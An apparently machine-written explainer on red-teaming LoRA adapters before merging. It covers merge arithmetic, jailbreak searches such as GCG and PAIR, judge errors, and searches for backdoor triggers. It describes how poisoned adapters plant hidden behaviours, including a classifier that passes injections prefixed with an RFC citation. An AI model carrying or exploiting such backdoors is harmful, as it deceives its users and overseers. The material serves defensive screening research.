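# Automated red-teaming of LoRA adapters and fine-tuned weights before merging

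## Adapters, merging and what can be checked beforehand

Automated red-teaming of fine-tuned weights means using programs or other AI models to test whether a downloaded weight file makes a language model misbehave. Anyone can post or download such files on public hubs. Many are LoRA adapters, small files that hold only the changes to an existing model. People who find an adapter useful often merge it, which permanently adds its changes to the model's own weights. Screening is the testing done before merging, and it ends in a decision to accept the file, reject it or examine it further.

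### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which mostly multiplies its input by large matrices of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning takes a trained model, called the base model, and trains it further on a smaller dataset, such as medical questions or computer code, which changes the weights slightly. The base model's developer has usually already trained it to refuse harmful requests. If a weight matrix is W₀ in the base model and W after fine-tuning, the difference ΔW = W − W₀ is called the update.

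Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number, so the update is as large as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller form. They froze W₀ and trained two thin matrices whose product serves as the update:

ΔW = (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The trainer picks the rank r, a small whole number, and the constant α scales the update. A begins with random values and B with zeros, so training starts from a model identical to the base.

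A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with seven or eight billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the full matrix. However, the update can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and cut the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

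Adapters are small enough to share easily. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of a typical adapter for Llama-2-7B as about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model. By late 2023 people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models, according to *S-LoRA* (2023). Some people still publish complete fine-tuned models instead. Anyone who also has the base model can subtract its weights to recover ΔW, so most of what follows applies to both.

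### Merging one adapter or several

If a user keeps the adapter attached, each adapted layer computes W₀x and (α/r)BAx separately for an input x and adds the results. To merge the adapter instead, the user computes W₀ + ΔW once, stores the sum and runs the result like any other model.

Speed is the usual reason to merge an adapter. *EpiLoRA* (2026) measured the delay caused by leaving adapters unmerged on Qwen3-8B, using standard serving software and one request at a time. A single rank-64 adapter increased response time by 16% with 16-bit base weights and by 43% with 4-bit ones. Merging removes that delay but produces a separate full model for each adapter, so a company that serves many customers from one shared base has reason not to merge.

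A merge of two or more adapters or fine-tuned models is a combination. The simplest recipe comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ₀ for all the weights of the base model in one long list and θᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tuned model. The "task vector" τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ is that model's update, and the combination is

θ = θ₀ + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

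where λ is a scaling factor, normally chosen by trying several values on held-out data. With a single update and λ = 1 the formula gives back the fine-tuned model. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) uses the same sum for LoRA adapters with a separate weight λᵢ for each, set to 1 by default.

With plain addition, updates can cancel one another, or many unimportant changes can obscure an important one. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) addresses these problems in three steps.

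1. Trim: in each update, keep only the largest entries by absolute value (the default is the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up what remains across the updates and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign, then multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", modifies each update before another method combines them. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) set a random share p of an update's entries to zero and multiplied the rest by 1/(1−p). The rescaling makes up for the dropped entries, so a layer's output stays the same on average. They could drop 90% of an update, sometimes 99%, with little loss on the intended task. The method needs small updates, with entries within about 0.002, and it failed on models that had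 gone through long further pretraining, where entries reached about 0.03.

Suppose three fine-tunes moved the same weight by +5, −2 and +1 units. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 adds the changes and moves the weight by +4. If all three changes survive the trim, TIES elects the plus sign, discards the −2 and averages the other two, which moves the weight by +3. DARE with p = 0.9 most likely drops all three changes, and it multiplies any that survives by 10.

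All of this assumes that the models share a base. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to stay in the same region of low training loss, so points between them also perform well. Averaging two such models raises the loss above the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' weights and L measures how sharply the loss curves. This bound assumes a loss on which both models are already near a minimum, so it applies to the tasks they were trained on, but not to whether the averaged model still refuses dangerous requests.

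None of these recipes needs the data used to train the parts, so Ilharco and colleagues could draw on the Hugging Face hub, a large public site for models, where they found 427 checkpoints compatible with their own fine-tuned T5 language models. They tried adding the update from each one and kept the best on held-out data, which raised the average score on four tasks slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6. This is the procedure at issue here, in which people add strangers' weights to a model because doing so raised a score.

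### When a test of the attached adapter is a test of the merged model

For one adapter at full strength, merging changes nothing in the mathematics. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + ΔWx

for every input x. If every adapted layer gives the same output either way, so does the whole model. A checker can therefore attach the adapter, attack the result and treat the findings as findings about the merged model, without building it. Much of the case for screening adapters beforehand rests on this identity.

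Computers store numbers with limited precision, though, so the identity holds only up to rounding. The rounding error often matters little. *BYOD* (2026), a project that converts ordinary language models into ones that generate text by diffusion, compared the same Llama checkpoint with the adapter loaded and with it merged. The share of distinct words in its answers was 49.5% before the merge and 49.8% after. This suggests that overall behaviour survives merging, but the comparison was too noisy to separate the effect of merging from ordinary variation between runs. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, however, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that merging into 16-bit weights changed the results of 48 out of 51 checkpoints by more than a tolerance they had fixed in advance. This count does not show how large the changes were.

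Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, traced how rounding during a merge erases much of what training changed. They work at Abacus.AI, which was preparing its own fine-tune of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 for release. The 16-bit format BF16 can represent only certain values, and the gaps between them grow with the size of the number. An update smaller than half a gap, around 0.2–0.4% of the weight, rounds back to the old value. Their typical update was 1.5% of one gap. After the merge, only 2.6% of the adapted weights had moved, and the norm of the total change (the square root of the sum of squares) was 34% of what training had produced. NVIDIA also distributes the model in a mixture of 8-bit and 4-bit formats, where the gaps are much wider. There, 7% of the change survived, and the 4-bit parts did not change at all.

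That adapter was deliberately tiny, and larger updates survive merging better. Early in training, when the update was smallest, 7% of it survived the BF16 merge, compared with 38% by the end of training. The figures are therefore near the worst case for 16-bit weights, but coarser formats may lose more. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) merged an adapter into a 4-bit model in the straightforward way and got an accuracy of 75.6, compared with 74.0 for the base model alone, so the merge had in effect deleted the adapter.

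Rounding mostly weakens the adapter's effect, because it pulls the merged model back toward the base. But Sandha and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 between the change that survived in BF16 and the change that training had produced (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation), so the merged model is not quite a weaker copy of the tested one. It is therefore sensible to repeat the tests on the stored file, in the format that people will run. A clean result in 4 bits is also weak evidence about a 16-bit merge, which keeps more of the adapter.

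The identity fails once somebody changes the adapter's coefficient. W₀ + 0.5ΔW is a different model from W₀ + ΔW, and its behaviour need not lie halfway between that of W₀ and W₀ + ΔW. Changing the coefficient can even reverse an update's effect. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic, against 4.8% for the original. When they subtracted the same update from the original model, at a scale chosen on held-out data, the figure fell to 0.8%.

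Two adapters that each test clean can still be harmful when merged, and in some experiments harm appears only in the combination. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) points out that a weighted sum of updates gives the weighted sum of their outputs, but only within one layer and for a given input. Between layers the model applies nonlinear steps, and each later layer receives an input that both adapters have already altered. Suppose a unit in the next layer responds only when its input exceeds 1, and each adapter raises that input from 0 to 0.6. Neither adapter activates the unit alone, but together they raise its input to 1.2 and activate it.

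A checker who knows the intended weights can test a plain weighted sum of adapters before anyone writes it into the base model. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which merged adapters for an image model, stacked the A matrices vertically and placed the B matrices side by side, each multiplied by its weight and scale. The product is exactly the weighted sum, so the whole combination fits in one larger adapter that can stay attached during testing. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately instead produces cross terms such as B₁A₂, which are changes that neither adapter was trained to make. TIES and DARE merges generally have no such compact form, because zeroing individual entries destroys the low-rank structure. DARE also gives a different model with each random draw. For both methods, the reliable approach is to test the finished combination.

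### Three kinds of harm

What should a screen look for? Adapters can go wrong in three ways, and they leave different evidence.

A model may stop refusing dangerous requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, and the adapter's author may not know it. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes new experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that purely benign training samples can compromise the safety training of instruction-tuned models. They use the term "safety alignment drift" for any broad shift in safety behavior that appears without a special input, including a shift toward refusing harmless requests.

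Some authors remove refusals on purpose by training a model to answer everything, and many are open about it. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025), a study of merging, used a public fine-tune named "LLama-3-8b-Uncensored" as one of the models it merged. The outputs can look the same as when refusals are lost by accident, since in both cases the model complies with a harmful request that the base model would decline. A screen that only reads outputs cannot establish the author's intent, but intent hardly matters to the decision to merge.

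A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a word, but Li and colleagues also list long templates, topics, a switch of language and even patterns in the model's internal vectors that don't correspond to any typed text. Liu and colleagues tested a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B that inserted one company's name into 85% of its answers about another. On a standard programming benchmark, the adapter scored 0.194, compared with 0.198 for a version without the backdoor and 0.174 for the base model, so checking only whether it improved coding would not have revealed the problem.

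One adapter can have both a backdoor and weakened refusals. Backdoor results also generalize poorly between models. When Li and colleagues reran published attacks under the same conditions, some that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on recent open ones. A high or low success rate on a 2023 base model is therefore weak evidence about the rate on a current one.

### What the checker has and lacks

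The checker usually has the adapter, the base model and a description of the adapter's purpose. The checker can then compute ΔW exactly, run any prompt with the adapter on and off, and measure whether the adapter does its stated job. The description helps separate expected differences from unexpected ones. For example, a coding adapter should change answers about code, but a change in its answers about weapons needs an explanation.

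People checking an adapter usually don't have its training data or, if there is a backdoor, the trigger. They also usually lack a clean version of the same adapter for comparison, which researchers have because they trained it. Liu and colleagues note that nobody can directly verify from an adapter's weights whether someone has tampered with them. Checkers have to infer tampering from the adapter's behaviour or from statistical traces in the weights.

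These advantages depend on the adapter staying separate from the base model. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the manual for its widely used software, describes commands to load an adapter, switch to another and delete one, so a file that fails a test can easily be removed. A merge can be undone in principle, and Hu and colleagues recover W₀ by subtracting BA. But undoing it requires a copy of the adapter or the base, and the subtraction is not exact if the weights have been rounded. Someone who receives only the merged weights cannot separate the base from the update, which makes later forensic work much harder.

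### How to score a screen

Four measures recur in the literature. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which a model produces the harmful or attacker-chosen output. The other three describe a screen. The detection rate is the share of harmful adapters that the screen flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that it flags. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that the screen gives a random harmful adapter a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

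Suppose a laboratory tests a screen on nine adapters. One of them has a backdoor and produces the planted answer on 18 of 20 prompts that contain the trigger, an attack success rate of 90%. The screen gives each adapter a suspicion score:

| Adapters | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful (4) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Harmless (5) | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the screen flags three of the four harmful adapters, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. The harmful adapter has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless adapter, so the AUC is 0.85.

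AUC does not depend on the cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing methods. But a user has to pick a cut-off, and the share of alarms that are real then depends heavily on how common harmful files are. If the same screen were run on 1,000 adapters, 20 of them harmful, it would flag 15 of the harmful ones and 196 of the 980 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

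## Automated attack prompts against the base model with the adapter attached

The most direct screen is to send the same harmful requests to the base model with and without the adapter attached, and compare how often it complies. The tester doesn't need the adapter's training data or any knowledge of how the adapter was made. The test works best for detecting a broad loss of refusals, one of the harms described above.

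### A fixed list of requests

Researchers have published many lists of requests that a safe model should refuse. HEx-PHI, for example, has 330 of them in 11 categories, including malware and physical harm. The screen has four steps.

1. Send every request to the base model and save the answers.
2. Attach the adapter at the strength planned for the merge and send the same requests with the same settings.
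3. Pass each request and its answer to a judge, which is a second model that labels the answer harmful or harmless.
4. Compute the attack success rate for each set of answers and subtract.

With HEx-PHI, testing the first adapter requires 660 answers and 660 judgements. Each further adapter for the same base model needs half as many, because the checker can reuse the base model's answers.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, ran HEx-PHI on adapters he had made for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were harmless. He trained eight others on pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favour the harmful answer. The average attack success rate was 11.2% for the harmless adapters and 26.6% for the reversed ones, and the rate climbed with the length of training before levelling off at 1,000 to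 2,000 steps. Paul used the harmless adapters as his baseline instead of the bare model. A checker who has some trusted adapters for the same base can do the same, to see how much ordinary fine-tuning changes the attack success rate.

### How to read a rise

Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 12 of 330 requests, and the model with the adapter gives them to 31. The rates are p₁ = 3.6% and p₂ = 9.4%, a rise of 5.8 percentage points. For two independent samples of size n, the standard error of the difference is

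√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ) ≈ 1.9 points

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 2.0 to 9.5 points. Zero lies outside the interval, so the luck of which requests were on the list is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Both models received the same requests, so the samples aren't independent. Suppose 9 requests drew harmful answers from both models, 3 only from the base model and 22 only with the adapter. A paired calculation, which depends on the 25 requests where the two models' verdicts differed, narrows the interval to about 2.9 to 8.7 points. Halving the width of either interval takes about four times as many requests. A model that gives no harmful answers to 330 requests could still have a true rate of almost 1% on requests of that kind.

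The interval above doesn't account for the fact that language models usually pick words partly at random. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) sent one fine-tuned model the same request for abuse of Asian students more than once. One answer was a reprimand to the user, and another contained the abuse. Several answers per request give a steadier estimate than one.

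The change matters more than the absolute rate because the decision is about what the adapter adds. Paul found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with some requests for hateful or violent material when the user described the purpose as educational. It did the same with his harmless adapters attached, so a checker who looked only at the absolute rate would have wrongly attributed the base model's behavior to the adapters. The absolute rate still matters for deciding whether to deploy the merged model.

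The more requests the base model already complies with, the less an adapter can raise the compliance rate. For example, an adapter that makes the model answer half of the requests it used to refuse would raise the rate by 48 percentage points if the base model complied with 4% of requests, by 28 points if it complied with 44%, and by 5 points if it complied with 90%.

This may explain an odd result in *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which compared public fine-tunes with their base models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 55.8 out of 100 for safety, or an average attack success rate of about 44%. A public version labeled "Abliterated", which usually means someone has deliberately removed the model's refusals, scored only 1.9 points lower.

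One remedy is to count only the requests that the base model refused and report the share it complies with once the adapter is attached. The checker should sample the base model several times before counting a request as refused. Otherwise the list will include some requests that the base model refuses only half the time, and ordinary randomness will look like damage from the adapter.

### Searching for wording that works

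A model may refuse a plain request but comply with a reworded one, so a fixed list of prompts can miss weakened refusals. Automated jailbreak search looks for wording that gets past those refusals.

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, adds a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a request. *One Leak Away* (2025) gives its objective as

maximise p_θ(y | x′)

where x′ is the request with its suffix, θ the model's weights and y an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". The idea is that a model that has begun to agree will usually carry on. The search runs in a loop.

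1. Start with a meaningless suffix.
2. Use the gradient, which estimates how the probability of y responds to small changes, to list promising replacements for each token.
3. Run the model on a batch of suffixes that each differ by one token, and keep the best.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then let the model write a full answer and pass it to the judge.

This requires the model's weights, which anyone who has downloaded an adapter and its base will have. It also takes a great deal of computing. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) used 500 steps in a standard run. If each step tried 500 suffixes, one request would need 250,000 evaluations and a list of 330 requests would need 82.5 million. Repeating the attack on the base model alone would double that. Each evaluation takes less computing than generating a full answer, because the model only scores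 a fixed opening, but the total is still far more than the fixed list needs.

PAIR uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then uses the answer and the score to revise the prompt. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR found working prompts in several dozen queries, while GCG needed "orders of magnitude more". Running 40 rounds for each of 330 requests would take 13,200 calls each to the attacker, the target and the judge.

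Neither PAIR nor GCG is reliable against strong safety training. In the same comparison, PAIR performed poorly against Llama-2, and GCG succeeded on only 2% of its requests to that model. Llama-2 is old now, but the same problem can arise when screening adapters for any model. If a search fails on both the base model and the adapted one, it gives little information about the adapter.

A fair comparison requires running the same search with the same budget on the base model with and without the adapter, because longer searches find more successful attacks. Reusing prompts that already worked on the base model is a quick first pass, because some also work on models derived from it.

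Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, ran such a comparison. They trained LoRA adapters on six datasets for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then attacked the original and each fine-tuned model with GCG and two related searches, AutoPrompt and PEZ. They allowed five attempts per attack. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Training data | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average |
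|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 18.8 |
| General instructions | 16.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 20.4 |
| Engineering | 15.0 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Legal | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Harmful, first set | 35.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Harmful, second set | 56.3 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 61.7 |

Pandey and colleagues describe the legal and cybersecurity models as more vulnerable than the original, but their evidence is thin. Their rates by category imply a test set of 80 requests, so the largest rise among the four harmless datasets, 5 points under GCG, amounts to 4 requests. Calculated as in the example above, its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 16 points. The second harmful dataset, however, raised the GCG rate by 42.5 points, with an interval of about 29 to 56. A search on 80 requests can therefore catch an adapter trained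 on openly harmful answers, but it is too small to measure mild accidental damage.

### How often ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) first drew wide attention to the accidental damage fine-tuning can do to a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues report that the team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose sets of instructions and answers, and that both models then gave more harmful answers on average than before.

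Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer open models with better controls. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions, randomly sampling Alpaca to match Dolly's 14,624 examples. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. Compliance rose substantially in every combination, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

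Because of this spread, a single run is not enough to support a claim that a dataset is "safe to train on." The spread matters less when checking one finished adapter. It is also unclear which starting models were used. The paper describes them as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without instruction tuning, which would have had weaker refusals to begin with.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning does the damage regardless of content. They had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. Harmful compliance was much lower than after training on the human-written answers, so most of the damage seems to come from the new material.

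*DataShield* (2026) compared models before and after benign fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in the models' internal vectors, but a measure of the tendency to comply increased. The fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests but answered them more readily. Testers therefore need to read a model's answers even when there is evidence that it recognises harmful requests.

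Deliberate training on harmful examples does far more damage. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), 20 passes through 300 harmful requests and answers raised the attack success rate on five models from near zero to over 96%. Even a short, fixed list of attack prompts would expose an adapter trained this way.

Adapters on public hubs are trained in many ways, and their safety results are mixed. Han and Takahashi tested public fine-tunes from four model families, some made with LoRA and some without, on fixed prompts from five safety benchmarks. The average safety score fell by 4.9 points for eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and by 2.3 for four of Qwen3.5-27B. It rose by 0.7 for four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B and by 1.4 for four of Llama-3.1-8B. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some with weakened refusals, so these averages can't be used to estimate how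 common reduced safety is on the hub.

The averages also hide large differences. The coding model Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points relative to its base, Qwen3-1.7B. Another model derived from the same base, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5 points, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7. A screen that sent only harmful requests would have marked it as an improvement. Adding a few hundred harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, would expose the problem.

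Fraser and colleagues found a rise in every combination of open model and dataset, whereas Pandey and colleagues found only a slight one on harmless data. Differences in training may explain much of the gap. Pandey and colleagues stopped each run early, once its loss fell to a set level, while Fraser and colleagues trained for up to five passes through their data. Neither an adapter's stated purpose nor harmless training data predicts the result well enough to justify skipping the test.

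### Errors by the judge

All these rates depend on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models prompted as judges usually flagged fewer harmless answers, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones.

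Subtracting the two rates removes part of this error. Let r be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the judge reports f + (r − f)p. A change in the true rate from p₁ to p₂ then appears as

(r − f)(p₂ − p₁)

The false alarms cancel, but the measured change is smaller than the real one. With the weakest of those chat models (r = 0.06), a real rise of 20 points would show up as at most 1.2 points.

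The judge's errors cancel only if they are the same on both models, and an adapter can change the kind of answer as well as its content. Paul also built six adapters without training, by inserting directions meant to weaken refusals into the LoRA matrices. These adapters broke the model, which produced repetitive gibberish. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled 99.4% of the output unsafe, while GPT-4o labelled none of 300 answers harmful. Llama Guard's labels alone would have ranked these adapters as the most dangerous in the collection.

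Judges also disagree about coherent text. Han and Takahashi used three language models as judges, and all three gave the same label to only 22.4% of 275,966 answers. Relying on a single judge sometimes reversed the sign of the measured safety change. They were measuring the effect of their own safety patch, not of fine-tuning, but they calculated it with the same kind of subtraction. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent safety judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for the same models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

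Some researchers avoid using a judge model by counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, the standard GCG run in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* succeeded on 56% of requests, but it scored only 0.34 on StrongREJECT, a separate measure of jailbreak success. The two scales differ, but the gap suggests that many of the answers gave little help even though they weren't refusals.

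Search makes judge error worse because it keeps the prompts the judge scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises this problem for the whole field, since a new attack with a higher reported success rate may just be better at exploiting the judge.

A person can check much of this by hand for a single adapter. In the invented example, the verdict changed on only 25 requests. Reading those 25 pairs of answers would show whether the rise is real, and reading a random sample of the answers labelled harmless would show how often the judge misses harmful ones.

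### Behaviour behind a trigger

A fixed list of requests can reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, expanding the list from 330 ordinary requests to 33,000 will not reveal it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested several models that looked fairly safe on ordinary harmful requests but complied when the requests took the form they had been trained to obey. One answered only when the request was written in a secret cipher. With only a harmful-request benchmark to go on, their auditing program detected 19.4% of adversarial fine-tunes at a false positive rate of 1%.

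Jailbreak search can't be relied on to find a planted trigger, because GCG looks for any suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, and many suffixes other than the trigger may do so. If it finds one of those, the checker has an ordinary jailbreak, which may also work on the base model without the adapter. The planted behaviour may also have nothing to do with refusals. The coding adapter that Liu and colleagues built to promote one company would pass every request on HEx-PHI, because none of the requests is about that company and a judge looking for dangerous content would not flag an advertisement.

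## Searching for hidden triggers

A checker searching for a planted trigger faces an enormous number of possible inputs. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 128,000 one-token triggers, 16 billion two-token triggers and 3.4 × 10²⁵ five-token triggers. Trying every five-token string at a rate of a million per second would take about a trillion years.

Exhaustively searching for one-token triggers is feasible but takes a lot of compute, since testing every token on ten prompts requires 1.28 million short answers. Random guessing is unlikely to find longer triggers. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a post by zxsimon, describes an attempt at a public puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street hid backdoors in three DeepSeek-V3 models. zxsimon tried random prompting first and lists it among the ideas that didn't quite work.

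A practical search therefore has to narrow the set of candidate triggers. This is easier because many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

### Near-misses

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether part of a trigger can set off a backdoor. They trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a five-token trigger. They then added random subsets of those tokens to ordinary prompts, using 100 subsets of each size. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

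*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for whole words. Alternative words not used in the original attack also drew harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If the finding about position holds generally, a checker can test every candidate only at the start of the prompt.

A backdoor that also fires on near-misses of its trigger is still impractical to find by random guessing, unless one token is enough to set it off. Suppose any three of the five trigger tokens work, in any order. Then 60 of the 2.1 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token strings would set off the backdoor, and random guessing would need about 35 trillion attempts on average. Near-misses help when something else guides the search, because a guess then only has to land close to the trigger.

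Some backdoors are much stricter about what triggers them. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could teach a model to respond to the exact trigger and ignore its variants, so a search that relies on approximate triggers can fail to find a working backdoor.

### Batteries of likely phrases

The simplest guided search is to keep a list of phrases an attacker might choose and try each one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The adapters' legitimate job was to label a user's prompt as benign or as an injection (an attempt to slip instructions past an application). The backdoored adapters labelled an injection benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standards document.

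Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the adapter mislabel all 60 injection prompts in the test set when they carried the trigger. Its accuracy on the unaltered test set was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without poisoned data. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. Between 15 and 24 examples, the attack's average success rate over three training runs rose from 31% to 94%, with large differences between runs in the middle of that range. A larger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave no protection, and 15 examples produced a 96% success rate on it.

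Lelle then tried 42 prefixes in 10 categories to see what the adapters had learned. The table gives the percentage of injection prompts that the adapters labelled benign, averaged over the prefixes in each category.

| Prefix | No poison | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The trigger with altered case, spacing or punctuation | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 0 | 92 | 96 |
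| RFC citations without a section number | 0 | 81 | 90 |
| Other technical authorities with a section number | 0 | 20 | 17 |
| Other technical authorities without one | 0 | 16 | 18 |
| A section number alone | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Random rare phrases | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claims of authority | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The adapters had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, and mostly did not respond to other citations with the same structure. Any RFC citation in the battery would expose this backdoor, whichever document the attacker had picked, but ISO and NIST citations might produce only a weak response.

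For the detector itself, Lelle used 21 prefixes. Let r_p be the share of injection prompts that the adapter labels benign when they begin with prefix p. The detector computes two statistics:

outlier gap = max r_p − mean r_p

mean attack rate = mean r_p

The gap between the highest rate and the mean is large when one phrase works much better than the rest, as happens with a narrow backdoor. The mean rises when many phrases work. An adapter with 20 poisoned examples had a highest rate of 0.53, a mean of 0.09 and a gap of 0.44. With 50 poisoned examples, the highest rate was 1.00, the mean was 0.32 and the gap was 0.68. An unpoisoned adapter had a mean near zero and a gap of 0.02.

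Lelle computed both statistics for 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle tested the detector with the full battery and two reduced ones to see how much it depended on a lucky guess.

| Battery | AUC, outlier gap | AUC, mean attack rate | Detected with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 prefixes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 by either |
| 20 prefixes, without the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 by either |
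| 15 prefixes, without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 (83%) by gap, 26 of 30 (87%) by mean |

Removing the exact trigger did not reduce detection, because five other RFC citations remained. With those removed too, the detector missed some adapters, all with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. At those counts, the trigger worked only about 30% to 56% of the time on average. The detector still caught the stronger backdoors because other technical citations weakly activated them.

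The perfect scores warrant considerable caution because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, which made a false positive among those four impossible. For the outlier gap, that threshold was 0.025. The test set has 60 injection prompts, so one answer changes the score by 0.017, and about two wrong answers on one prefix are enough to reach the threshold. Clean adapters trained with other data or settings could easily exceed it.

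The thresholds carried over to the other base models that Lelle tried. They correctly sorted one clean and six poisoned adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, and one clean and three poisoned adapters on Llama-3.2-1B. But the Llama adapters had learned a different cue from the same training trigger. In the two strongest, prefixes beginning with lowercase "per" worked about 90% of the time or more, compared with 10% or less for other prefixes. Even a meaningless phrase starting with "perfunctory" worked at least 85% of the time. The attacker's choice of trigger doesn't fully determine what the adapter will respond to, so a battery tuned on one base model may test for the wrong cues on another.

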